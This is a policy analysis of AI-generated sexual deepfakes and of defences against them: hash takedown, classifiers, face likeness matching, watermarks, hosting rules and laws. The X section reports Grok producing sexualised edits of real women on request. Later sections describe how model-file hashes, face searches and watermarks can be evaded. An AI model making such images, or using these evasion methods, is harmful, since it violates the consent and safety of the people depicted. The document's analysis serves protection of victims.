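*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured the supply of software for making fakes of real people. It listed every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image generators and add-ons. Nearly all of these produce realistic pictures of a particular person. There were 34,439 of them, downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024.

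The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models of all kinds. About 2,080 of these depicted real people, and 96% of those depicted women. Not all the targets were famous. One person depicted by a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

Most of the "Celebrity" models were LoRA add-ons. Many uploaders reported training with as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a home computer. Many people have more than 20 pictures of themselves on public social media accounts.

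These figures show what is available, not how much abuse takes place. One download might lead to no pictures or to thousands. Mai and colleagues describe 35,000 variants as capable of producing non-consensual images. That number seems to come from this count, but Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags. The count also omits models kept or shared privately.

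### Fakes from a single photograph

Newer tools don't need a separate model for each person. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a modified Stable Diffusion model can generate a fake nude image of someone from a single photograph. The study also cites an audit of 20 nudification websites that found prices as low as $0.06 a picture.

On 4chan's Adult Requests board, people post a photograph and ask others to make a sexual fake of the person in it. The researchers collected 3,661 threads over 41 days in early 2026 and used image classifiers to find 24,105 fakes, 55.8% of which showed people who were not celebrities. In earlier studies, that share was 4.7%, but part of the difference comes from where researchers looked, since MrDeepFakes allowed only celebrities as targets. The 55.8% is approximate because the software that identified celebrities was wrong on 12 of 100 test images.

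Requests for fakes of ordinary people outnumbered requests for fakes of celebrities by nearly three to one. Requesters generally lacked the skills to make the fakes themselves, and the most active maker posted 780 items. One person with a model on a private computer can therefore supply many others who don't have one.

On X, people can make and post a fake in one step. xAI's chatbot, Grok, is built into X, so a user can reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to edit it, and the result appears in the same public thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok generated an image in about 50,000 of them, and about 3% of those 50,000 produced a sexualised picture of a real person. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets.

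A victim cannot hash such a picture in advance, because it does not exist until Grok posts it. But xAI runs the model, so it can refuse the request, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do. This control evidently does not guarantee that a company will prevent abuse. xAI already had good reason to refuse, yet the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, soon after xAI introduced image editing in December 2025.

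Some of these pictures would also fall outside StopNCII's criteria, because a fake of a woman in a tight costume might not count as semi-nude. In the conversations that produced sexualised pictures, 54.1% of requests involved changing the person into a sexualised outfit, while 42.2% involved removing clothes or adding nudity.

### Fakes in young people's reports

Since 2025, Report Remove, the British service for under-18s, has let users say whether they believe a picture of them is fake. The newest figures are in IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

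| | All of 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with at least some imagery the child believed was fake | 397 | 420 |
| Number of these in which analysts confirmed illegal imagery | 221 | 268 |

Suspected fakes featured in 21% of all reports in 2025 and in 19% of those that analysts acted on. The monthly number of reports with suspected fakes then more than doubled in 2026. The service may be receiving more reports of every kind, so the share involving fakes has not necessarily grown. According to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, reports of sexual extortion have also passed their total for 2025.

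The figures depend on whether the child believes the picture is fake, and "fake" covers anything from AI to ordinary photo editing. Analysts check whether the picture is illegal, but this does not establish how it was made. Most encounters with fakes never reach the service. A survey that Hawkins and colleagues cite found that 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexual deepfake, which would be several hundred thousand people.

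Report Remove probably also gives a skewed picture of who the targets are. According to the IWF, 79% of the illegal images that its users reported in 2025 showed boys, and boys filed nearly all the reports involving extortion. But IWF's *AI nudification app ban and on-device protections for children welcomed* (2025) reports that girls appeared in 98% of the AI-made abuse images and videos that the charity confirmed in 2024 and for which it recorded the child's sex. Boys may more often have a copy to submit, because a blackmailer may send the fake with the threat.

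### Which fakes a hash can find

A hash of a fake image finds copies of it, just as a hash of a photograph does. PDQ and PhotoDNA measure patterns of light and dark, so they work the same way whether a camera or a generator produced the image. StopNCII accepts fakes, and the IWF adds realistic AI-made abuse images to its hash list, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports a total of 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse for 2025. The IWF found 4,586 images that year, so over 40% of the total were videos, which are harder to match. In the first half of 2026, it found more AI-generated images than in all of 2025.

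Suppose a man uses a nudification tool on a holiday photo of a colleague and posts the result. She finds the fake, saves it and hashes it. Participating platforms can now block copies of that picture.

A victim will probably need a separate hash for each new fake. The most common image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so a new run with different noise can produce a different pose, room or camera angle. The PDQ hashes of two such pictures should differ by about as much as those of unrelated photographs.

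Undressing tools may be a partial exception, because they keep the face and background of the original photograph. Two fakes made from the same photograph might differ only in the details of the body, in which case one hash could catch both. But such edits made up only 15% of the still images in the 4chan study. The rest placed the person in an entirely generated scene.

A victim also cannot hash a fake she has never seen. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found that fakes of non-celebrities on 4chan rarely spread beyond the thread where they first appeared. She would have little reason to look there.

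StopNCII does not accept the original behind a fake, so she cannot use it to hash the holiday photograph before anyone misuses it. Even if she could, PDQ would probably miss many of the fakes. No published experiment appears to have measured the perceptual distance between a clothed photograph and a nudified version of it, or between two nudified versions of the same photograph.

The closest evidence comes from tests of other edits. Dalins and colleagues found that PDQ performed well when they added minor features to a picture but poorly when they removed or altered content. In their test, PDQ missed just over half of the copies with a solid logo, which covered at most about 6% of the picture if it was square. Clothes usually cover more than that in a portrait or a full-length photograph. But the logo contrasted sharply with its surroundings, and replacing a pale dress with pale skin might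 change the hash less. The result would also depend on how much of the frame the person fills.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested 21 image fingerprints on many kinds of altered copies, including partly edited ones. Some use neural networks and tolerate larger changes than older methods do. The best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65.0% of altered images, at a setting that allowed one false match in 10 million comparisons. However, this figure combines many kinds of alteration, and the benchmark was designed for tracing where ordinary media came from, so it doesn't show how well fingerprints match a nudified image to its original. Researchers could measure this without harming anyone by nudifying pictures of invented people, like those in the X audit, and publishing the distances between the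 fingerprints of the original and altered images.

Even if the hash of the holiday photograph matched the fake, it would match the original photograph more closely. A platform that blocked every match would remove the innocent picture from her account and her friends' accounts. To avoid this, it would need a second check, such as software that detects nudity, and block only the matches that contain nudity.

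### How reposting changes the result

The share of uploads that hash matching can block depends on how often people repost each fake. Suppose people upload each fake k times in total, and the victim adds its hash to the bank after m uploads. That leaves k − m uploads that a platform could block. If a share s of all uploads goes to participating platforms, the scheme blocks s(k − m)/k of the total, or nothing if k is no larger than m.

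The table compares three ways to reach 50 uploads, on the assumption that 60% of uploads go to participating platforms and that the victim hashes each fake after two uploads.

| Different fakes | Uploads of each | Uploads left after hashing | Expected number blocked | Share of all uploads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 28.8 | 57.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 30 | 18 | 36% |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

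The assumed 60% is at the top of the range that the Revenge Porn Helpline's records suggest. If the figure were one third, the bottom of that range, the scheme would block 32% of uploads in the first row and 20% in the second.

Hashing a fake quickly matters most when people upload it only a few times. If the victim hashes each fake after one upload instead of two, the share of uploads blocked rises from 36% to 48% for a fake uploaded five times, but only from 57.6% to 58.8% for one uploaded 50 times. If a blackmailer sends her the fake and she hashes it before he posts it, the scheme blocks 60% of uploads, however many there are.

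The number of uploads can vary widely between fakes, which an average doesn't show. Suppose people upload one of ten fakes 41 times and each of the other nine once. The average is still five uploads per fake, but the scheme blocks 46.8% of all uploads instead of 36%, because most are copies of the fake that spread widely.

The calculation leaves out several things that would lower the benefit. It assumes that the software recognises every copy, but if it recognised 80%, the share blocked in the first row would fall from 57.6% to about 46%. It also assumes that the victim finds and hashes every fake, and with ten fakes she would have to do this ten times. A perpetrator may also take a blocked picture to another site. The calculation also omits a possible added benefit, since blocking one upload may prevent reposts by people who would have seen it there. Finally, it treats every upload as equally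 harmful, although the first two could be the ones her family sees.

Perhaps the most serious omission is that blocking can change what the perpetrator does. If Instagram rejects a fake, he can generate a different one and try again, whereas he would eventually run out of real photographs. A perpetrator who generates new fakes often enough moves from the first row of the table towards the last, where hashing achieves nothing.

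None of these studies measured how often people repost a single fake. The 4chan researchers found material about one celebrity in 38 threads, but that could include many different pictures. If fakes of ordinary people usually stay in one thread, hashing would help those people less than it would help a celebrity whose fake goes viral. It could still help a schoolgirl if pupils share the same fake of her on participating platforms.

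### Bans on nudification tools

Because hashing does little against fakes that people post only once, governments have also tried to restrict the tools that make them. An EU ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), but it is too new for any evidence of its effects. The British government announced a plan to outlaw such tools in December 2025, after the IWF had campaigned for a ban.

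A ban could have the most effect on websites and apps, because anyone with a phone can use them and their operators depend on other companies. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, identify 11 kinds of technology behind AI-made intimate images, including search engines, app stores, advertising and payment systems. They cite an audit of 85 nudification sites, 62 of which used services from Amazon or Cloudflare. A regulator could disrupt many such sites, without finding their operators, by persuading those two companies to drop them.

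Evidence from an earlier disruption suggests that users adapt. In late April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and within a week MrDeepFakes lost a crucial service provider and shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* tracked activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. It used trends in other kinds of pornography on the same sites to estimate what would have happened without these events. Posts and requests for fakes did not fall below that estimate on any of the three sites and often rose above it.

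Some of the increase probably came from MrDeepFakes users moving to other sites, so the total across all sites could still have fallen. On one site, the rise began before the two events. The study ended before the American removal duty took effect, so it shows how users reacted to a new law and the closure of a forum, not to sustained enforcement.

A ban on tools cannot disable a model that someone already has on a private computer. The owner can also keep making fakes for other people, as providers on 4chan do, and a ban on websites might send some of the sites' users to such forums. But many casual users would not bother to go there, and a 14-year-old acting on impulse may give up if the first few websites do not work.

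Criminal law can apply to images kept on private computers if it covers making an image as well as sharing it. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares such laws. In England and Wales, a 2025 Act made it an offence to create an intimate image of another adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one. In South Korea, making a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one carries up to three. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish an image or threaten to publish it, but not to make a fake and keep it.

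Police still have to learn that a private fake exists. They might find one while searching a computer in another case, but otherwise they will probably learn of it only after the maker shares it or threatens someone with it. Laws against making fakes can also be unclear about who is responsible. Ding and colleagues note that several American states criminalise creation without clearly defining who counts as a creator. The creator could be the person who typed the request, the website operator or the company that trained the model.

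### Rules at model-hosting sites

Sites that host models can block them before anyone downloads them. When Hawkins and colleagues checked, Hugging Face banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents, but they still found almost 200 models of real people there. Civitai had weaker rules, which prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly prohibit a model that could make them, as long as its example pictures were not explicit.

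Sites appear able to enforce such rules when they try. Civitai also banned realistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models for making them. Banning a few prolific uploaders could help too, since one person had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models.

Deleting a model after release is much less effective. The 4chan study found links to 1,451 explicitly sexual models, nearly all on a single website that archives models from elsewhere. Nearly all the models there came from Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% had disappeared from the original site at least once, but people could still download them from the archive.

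These rules would also protect celebrities more than other people. Of the 864 sexual add-ons in the 4chan study that each depicted a particular person, 98.6% targeted female celebrities. Deleting an add-on that depicts an actor makes it harder to produce convincing pictures of her, but someone who wants to make a nude image of a neighbour needs only her photograph and a general-purpose model. A hosting site cannot control the copy of that model on his computer, although it can stop offering better versions.

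### Classifiers for new sexual images

A classifier is software that learns from examples to estimate what a picture shows. It can flag a picture that nobody has reported, wherever it was made. Platforms can therefore use classifiers to flag a fake made on a private computer when it is first posted and there is no hash to match.

Nudity is much easier to detect than abuse. A platform that bans nudity can remove a nude picture without knowing who is in it or whether it is real. On an adult site, nudity is almost no evidence of abuse. Even proof that a picture is AI-made would not be enough to show abuse, because some performers sell AI-made pictures of themselves. No classifier can determine from the picture alone whether the person consented.

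Software that detects AI-made pictures also has difficulty with undressing edits. In the 4chan study, a commercial detector classified 2,363 of the 15,902 fake images as real, because most of each picture was a genuine photograph. The researchers trained another classifier to find these edits, and it made no errors on undressed pictures in its validation set. But the researchers had only 206 images for the whole project, too few to show how the classifier would perform on millions of uploads.

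The Grok study also indicates how often such software makes mistakes. Fontana and colleagues gave a large AI model each conversation, including the original picture and Grok's version, and asked whether Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person on request. The model flagged 2,643 conversations, but only about 1,500 remained after people checked them, so more than two in five flags were wrong. A platform that sees only the finished fake would have less information than the model had.

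False alarms matter more when abuse is a small share of uploads. Suppose 100 of a million uploads are new sexual fakes, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 100 for every fake it caught. If 5,000 of the uploads contained nudity and the platform ran the classifier only on those, it would produce about 49 false alarms, few enough for moderators to check.

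Classifiers and hashes can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Suppose a classifier flags the first upload of a fake, a moderator confirms that it is abusive, and the platform sends its hash to a shared bank. Other platforms can then block copies even if the woman in the picture does not know that it exists. For a fake with five uploads, sharing the hash after one upload instead of two raises the share of uploads blocked from 36% to 48%, the same effect as a faster report from her.

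Classifiers can also run on phones, where they can check pictures in encrypted messages without sending them to a company. The British government said in its December 2025 plan that it wanted to make it impossible for children's devices to send, receive or share nude images. In October 2026, the IWF called for swift action on nudity-blocking technology for teenagers' phones. If a boy made a fake of a classmate on his home computer, such software could stop his friends from receiving it on their phones, but it would not stop him from showing it to them on his own screen.

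## Whether victims could register a face, a voice or a model file

Hash takedown works on a leaked photograph because several conditions usually hold. The victim has a specific file to hash, harmful copies look enough like that file for software to match them, and people post the copies on services that can check uploads. A match also leaves little to dispute, because the person in the picture has already objected to it.

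Since a victim cannot hash a fake before it exists, she could instead register something that isn't tied to a single picture, such as her face, her voice or the model file that produces the fakes. Each of these could catch material that a hash misses, but each fails to meet at least one of the conditions that make hashing work.

### How software matches a face

Likeness matching searches uploads for a person, where hash matching searches for copies of a file. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US standards agency NIST, sets out the steps:

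1. The software finds the face in a picture and aligns it.
2. A neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding.
3. The software compares this template with a stored one and calculates how similar they are.
4. If the similarity reaches a threshold chosen by the system's owner, the software treats the two faces as the same person.

Developers train the network so that two pictures of one person give similar numbers and pictures of different people don't. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. If a woman's stored template is (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and a new fake of her gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.5), the Euclidean distance between them is about 0.14. A stranger's template of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) is about 0.93 away from hers. With a threshold of 0.4, only the fake matches.

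Likeness matching can find a fake that nobody has seen before, because a convincing fake has to look like the victim, and the template measures that resemblance. It doesn't work on pictures that show no face, including intimate pictures in which people left out their faces as a precaution.

Poor lighting, blur, low resolution and extreme angles all make faces harder to match, though much less than they once did. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a collection of photographs of 12 million other people and searched it with ten programs. Even a search using a full-profile photograph of him from 2014 returned the portrait as the top result.

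### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube runs this kind of search on new uploads. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), the tool began as a pilot with well-known creators in 2025. YouTube opened it to members of its Partner Program that October, to a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists in March 2026, and to all adult creators that May. It is still experimental and unavailable in some countries. Meta began testing face matching in 2024 to detect scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces.

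To enrol, a person must be over 18 and own or manage a YouTube channel. She submits a government identity document and a short video of her face, and verification can take five days. According to YouTube's help page, the software builds a template of her face from that video and from images of her in her own uploads. It then scans each new upload once but does not scan older videos, so a fake posted before she enrols will not appear in her results.

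She reviews the matches herself and can ask YouTube to remove a video for breaching her privacy, file a copyright request if it reuses her own footage, or leave it online. Removal isn't automatic. Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators* lists factors that YouTube considers, including whether the video is realistic, carries an AI label and shows a uniquely identifiable person.

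Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds:

- The person gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- Nobody altered the footage or made it with AI.
- The person does not appear in the video.

*YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) notes that YouTube has not disclosed how many disputes succeed or whether a human reviews every one.

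As these grounds show, a face match leaves much undecided. When Instagram matches a StopNCII hash, the moderator mostly has to confirm that the picture is intimate and consider whether the submission is honest. When YouTube matches a politician's face, the video could be a fraudulent advertisement, a comedy sketch, a news report about the fraud or a campaign video that the politician approved. According to the help page, results may also include genuine clips of the enrolled person, which she cannot have removed under YouTube's privacy rules.

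YouTube has not published the number of matches or removals. Amjad Hanif, its vice-president for creator products, described the volume of removal requests as "really, really low" because most matches turned out to be fairly benign, according to techyes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, which seems to reproduce a report from The Verge. If the remark is accurate, automatically deleting matches would remove a great deal of harmless video. However, it describes established creators. A schoolteacher who has never posted a video of herself would probably get far fewer matches, and a larger share of them might be abusive.

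The tool does little yet about intimate images. YouTube bans pornography, so most sexual fakes appear on other sites, which would need to run a similar search to find them. People under 18 also cannot enrol, though children are targets of such fakes too.

### How many strangers would match

The platform in the earlier example receives 100 million uploads a day. If each upload contains one face, and the software compares it with the faces of 1 million enrolled people instead of a hash bank, the software makes 100 trillion comparisons a day.

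| False-match rate per comparison | False matches a day | For each enrolled person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 every 10 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 100 a day |

The last row uses a current benchmark setting. Grother charts how often software misses a genuine match when its threshold allows one false match in a million, and cites Apple's claim of about the same rate for Face ID. That rate is good enough to unlock a phone, where the software compares one face with one owner, but here it would produce an average of one false match per upload. The platform would need a far stricter threshold, which would make the software miss more fakes. YouTube has not published its rate.

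Enrolling more people raises the total number of false matches but not the number each person has to review, which depends only on the number of uploads and the error rate. At the rate in the first row, each person would get one false match every ten days even if everyone enrolled. That might be tolerable for someone who only has to dismiss a stranger's cooking video, but it would be much worse if the software also blocked the video.

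The errors would affect some groups more than others. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches arise mainly because faces are anatomically similar, and the software's training data may have included too few people from some groups. Grother reports that one program, tested on men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold, wrongly matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550. In 2019, NIST found that false-match rates often differed between groups by factors of ten to more than 100. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that disparities persisted in the September 2026 results.

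Low resolution causes false matches too, which is a concern for small or heavily compressed videos. Identical twins, another source of error, make up about 0.7% of people in the United States by Grother's figures, so a service with a million enrolled people might include about 7,000 whose twin's ordinary videos would keep appearing for review.

A platform could reduce the errors by searching for faces only in uploads that contain nudity. If 0.5% of uploads did, the daily comparisons would fall from 100 trillion to 500 billion, and a false match rate of one in a billion would produce 500 errors instead of 100,000. This would also remove most news and satire from the results. But each remaining error would show the enrolled person a nude picture of a stranger who looks like her. A performer's lawful work could also be removed because someone with a similar face objected to it. Platform staff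 would have to compare the faces before showing the picture to anyone.

### What a face template gives away

A stolen face template would put a victim at greater risk than a stolen hash. The template could help someone find her at a protest, outside a clinic or in the background of a tourist's video, while the hash could help them find only one photograph. The template is also harder to make safe after a theft, because she can withdraw a hash and stop using the photograph but cannot change her face.

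Victims who use likeness matching also lose the anonymity that StopNCII offers. YouTube stores a victim's legal name, verification video and template for up to three years after she last signs in, unless she turns the feature off. The identity check is justified, because without it a stalker could enrol a woman's face and receive a list of every new video in which she appeared. Public face search engines such as PimEyes, which Grother's talk also mentions, already show how useful such a search could be to a stalker.

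The person who posted a fake may learn the victim's name as well. In May 2026, PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* reported that YouTube did not share a complainant's name with the uploader. Under the August announcement about likeness claims, the uploader's page will show who filed the claim and whose likeness the software detected. A representative can file for the victim, but her name would still appear. This matters more to a woman whose fake was circulating without her name than to a film star, whose name the uploader already knows.

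YouTube scans every face in new uploads, including children's, to find enrolled faces, so the system also affects people who never enrol. The company discards the data on faces that do not match and says it cannot identify anyone who has not enrolled. It relies on consent to process enrolled people's data and on its own and others' "legitimate interests" to process everyone else's. The protection for people who have not enrolled therefore depends mainly on whose face templates are on the list. If a government forced a platform to add a dissident's template, the same scan could flag every new video showing the dissident.

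Someone could hide a face search inside a system that appears to match only copies. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained a neural network to compute perceptual hashes and also to recognise one chosen person. It still detected copied images well, and it identified the target 67% of the time. The system's operator could start the search by adding one image to the hash bank. PDQ is much less open to this trick because its code is public and contains no trained network.

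### Whether platforms could protect or share templates

Face templates can also reveal more than PDQ hashes do. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, report that more than 90% of the time, earlier attacks on unprotected templates rebuilt a face close enough to the original to pass the recognition software's check. By comparison, the best portrait that Hawkes and colleagues rebuilt from a PDQ hash was far outside PDQ's recommended match threshold.

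Encrypting the templates is not enough if the server also stores the key, because a thief who copies everything gets both. Websites avoid this problem with passwords by storing only a cryptographic hash, but this doesn't work for faces because two photographs of the same face never give exactly the same template. A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic method that allows for these differences. At enrolment, it converts the template into a random-looking string and some helper data, and the server keeps only these. When the person returns, the software uses the helper data to turn her slightly different new template into the same string. Someone who steals both the string and the helper data should not be able to reconstruct her face from them.

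Prabhakar and colleagues showed that the helper data in existing schemes of this type leaked information about the face. Their attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. They then designed a scheme that resisted every attack they tried. Its proof of security depends on how varied people's templates are.

Their scheme is designed for logging in, where the user says who she is and the server checks one record. A likeness service would have no name to start from, so it would have to try the helper data of every enrolled person on every face in a video, which could be far too slow for a million people. The scheme also would not limit what the platform could do, because any system that can recognise an enrolled woman in a fake can also recognise her in a genuine video.

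A victim would benefit most if she could enrol once and have every platform search for her, as StopNCII lets her do with hashes. But a shared bank of face templates would give every participating company, including pornography sites, a way to recognise her. Templates from different developers are also generally not interchangeable, and the developers' programs score matches on different scales. In one of Grother's examples, two recent programs both found a strong match between old photographs of John Lennon, one with a score of 6,803.72 and the other with 0.4118. The platforms would therefore all have to use the same program, or each would need her photograph, which StopNCII never asks for.

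For most people, a safer design would be a temporary search on one platform. A woman who knows that a forum's members are making fakes of her could enrol for three months, limit the search to sexual images and have her face template deleted afterwards. This would not help someone who does not know she is a target, but it would avoid a permanent record of millions of faces.

### Removing a model trained on one person

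A person-specific model seems easier to deal with than a face because it is a file. If someone trains a LoRA add-on on 20 pictures from a student's Instagram account and uploads it to a hosting site, she can report the page without having the file. The host can then hash the file, delete it and block exact copies, with practically no false matches if the hash is cryptographic. Sharing the hash with other hosts could catch exact copies there too, including on archive sites that preserve deleted models, if those sites agreed to check.

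Matching a model file also leaves less room for dispute about harm than matching a face, at least for private individuals. A model that reproduces a student's face has few plausible uses that she would accept. A model of a head of government could produce satire as well as sexual images, so a host would have to either ban all models of real people or find a way to judge their purpose.

A cryptographic hash of a model file is easy to defeat. Editing the title stored in the file changes the hash but not the model. Converting the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which people do to save space, also changes the hash and usually makes little visible difference to the pictures.

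Comparing the weights directly would catch small changes, but not every attempt to disguise a copy. A LoRA stores two tables of numbers that the software multiplies together. If someone doubles every number in one table and halves every number in the other, the stored numbers change, but their product and the resulting pictures stay the same. The host could detect this by comparing the products, but would still miss a new model that someone else trained on different pictures of the same student.

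The host could look for that new model by generating test pictures with uploaded models and searching them for the student's face. She would have to supply a photograph or template, which brings back the privacy problems of likeness matching. The host would also have to choose prompts that made the model produce her face, and an uploader could train the model to produce it only in response to a secret word.

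A shared list of model hashes needs some protection too. Nobody can rebuild a model from its cryptographic hash, but if an archive lets people search by hash, they could use a public list of banned models to find the files.

Removal is most useful soon after somebody uploads a model, when few people have downloaded it.

### Watermarks and records of origin

C2PA, an industry standard for provenance, attaches a signed history of a file's origin and edits. A screenshot does not carry that history, so a service needs another way to match the picture to its record, such as a watermark hidden in the pixels or a fingerprint it can compute and look up in a registry.

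In the October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, watermarks and fingerprints often failed on different copies, so using both helped. At least one of them worked on 69% of the altered image copies, but the other 31% lost their connection to the record.

A watermark detector can also report a watermark in an unmarked image. The TrustMark family of detectors did so for 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, which would be 59,000 to 153,000 errors in a million images. The researchers recommend testing for the particular message that the verifier expects. Their test allows at most one false match in a million for each message, assuming that the bits decoded from an unmarked image are random.

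The larger problem for a victim of intimate image abuse is that a watermark can show that a certain generator made a picture, but not who is in it or whether that person consented. Victims also don't need to prove to StopNCII that a picture is AI-generated. A watermark could be more useful to investigators. If a company's generator put a different code in each customer's pictures, the company could tell the police which account had made the fake.

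The EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a form that machines can detect. Since 2 December 2026, this requirement has covered systems that were on the market before August as well as newer ones. It may make fakes from commercial services easier to trace, but it will do less about fakes from open-weight models, whose users can switch off the marking. Users can also add noise to a finished picture and rebuild it with another model. Earlier research cited in the benchmark proved that this method can remove invisible watermarks from pixels.

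Watermarking may interfere with hash matching. When the researchers added watermarks to images, 62.0% of them no longer matched their originals under the threshold of ISCC, an open standard that, like PDQ, hashes broad wave patterns. A platform that watermarked uploads before comparing them with a hash bank might therefore miss copies. The result may not apply to PDQ, but platforms can avoid the risk by checking hashes before adding watermarks.

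### Laws that protect a likeness

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives people a right to have intimate images removed, but it does not cover many humiliating fakes of clothed people. A wider right over a person's face and voice would cover more of these fakes. US Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn have sponsored the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. YouTube supports the bill, which had not passed as of mid-November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

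In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic AI-made imitations of their face, body or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire.

Such laws could give a woman a claim over a fake that shows her in a tight costume, which might fall outside StopNCII's criteria, and she would not have to argue that the picture was intimate. Companies would also have a stronger reason to build likeness matching. But she would still need a way to find the picture, and platforms would still have to decide what counted as satire. If platforms faced penalties only for leaving fakes online, they would have an incentive to remove lawful posts too, and critics see the same incentive in the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

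### Voices, text and leaked personal data

The conditions that make hash takedown work also help to show which other harms it could address.

| What a victim might register | Does she have something to submit? | Would harmful copies match? | Could a service check for them? | Would a match show harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her voice | Yes, a recording | Yes, if the clone is good | On video sites, but not in phone calls | No, it could be an authorised clone or an impression |
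| A false statement about her | Only once she has seen it | Not after rewording | In public posts | No, a denial may repeat it |
| Her phone number | Yes | Yes, once software standardises the format | In public posts and search results | Often, but she may have published it herself |
| A scan of her passport | Yes | Yes, but other people's passports might match too | In public posts and file storage | Nearly always |

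**Voices.** YouTube has begun to match voices as well as faces, which *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes as an extra layer to make the search for deepfakes more accurate. On 4 December, YouTube began introducing a separate tool that looks for AI imitations of participating artists' singing. The artist can request removal or leave the song online, according to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026). YouTube has not said how often the tool mistakes a human singer with a similar voice for an AI copy.

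These tools could help a musician whose imitators want a large audience, but they would not help a grandfather who gets a call from a clone of his grandson's voice asking for money. Nobody uploads the call to a platform, and he may have paid before anyone could check it.

**False text.** An exact hash can find copies of a false accusation but not reworded versions, which anyone can write in seconds and a language model can produce by the hundred. Software that compares meanings would find many of these, but it would also find a newspaper article reporting that the accusation is false, and a true account of someone else with the same name. Comparing two texts can't settle the main question, which is whether the accusation is true.

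**Phone numbers and addresses.** Exact matching works for phone numbers, but hashing does not hide them, because there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could hash them all in ten seconds and then look up every number on the list. Private set intersection would protect the list better than sharing the hashes. The platform would still have to distinguish a stalker's post from a plumber's own advertisement, so it would need to ask the number's owner before removing anything.

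Of the other things a victim might register, a leaked passport scan or page of medical records comes closest to an intimate photograph. The victim usually has a copy or can request one, strangers rarely have a good reason to publish it, and a public post is easy to check. But two people's passports share a layout and differ mostly in the small print and one small photograph, so a perceptual hash such as PDQ might match them by mistake. A cryptographic hash would avoid this but miss compressed copies. A workable service might use a perceptual hash to find possible copies and then read the name or document number to confirm the match, but the victim would have to register that information too.
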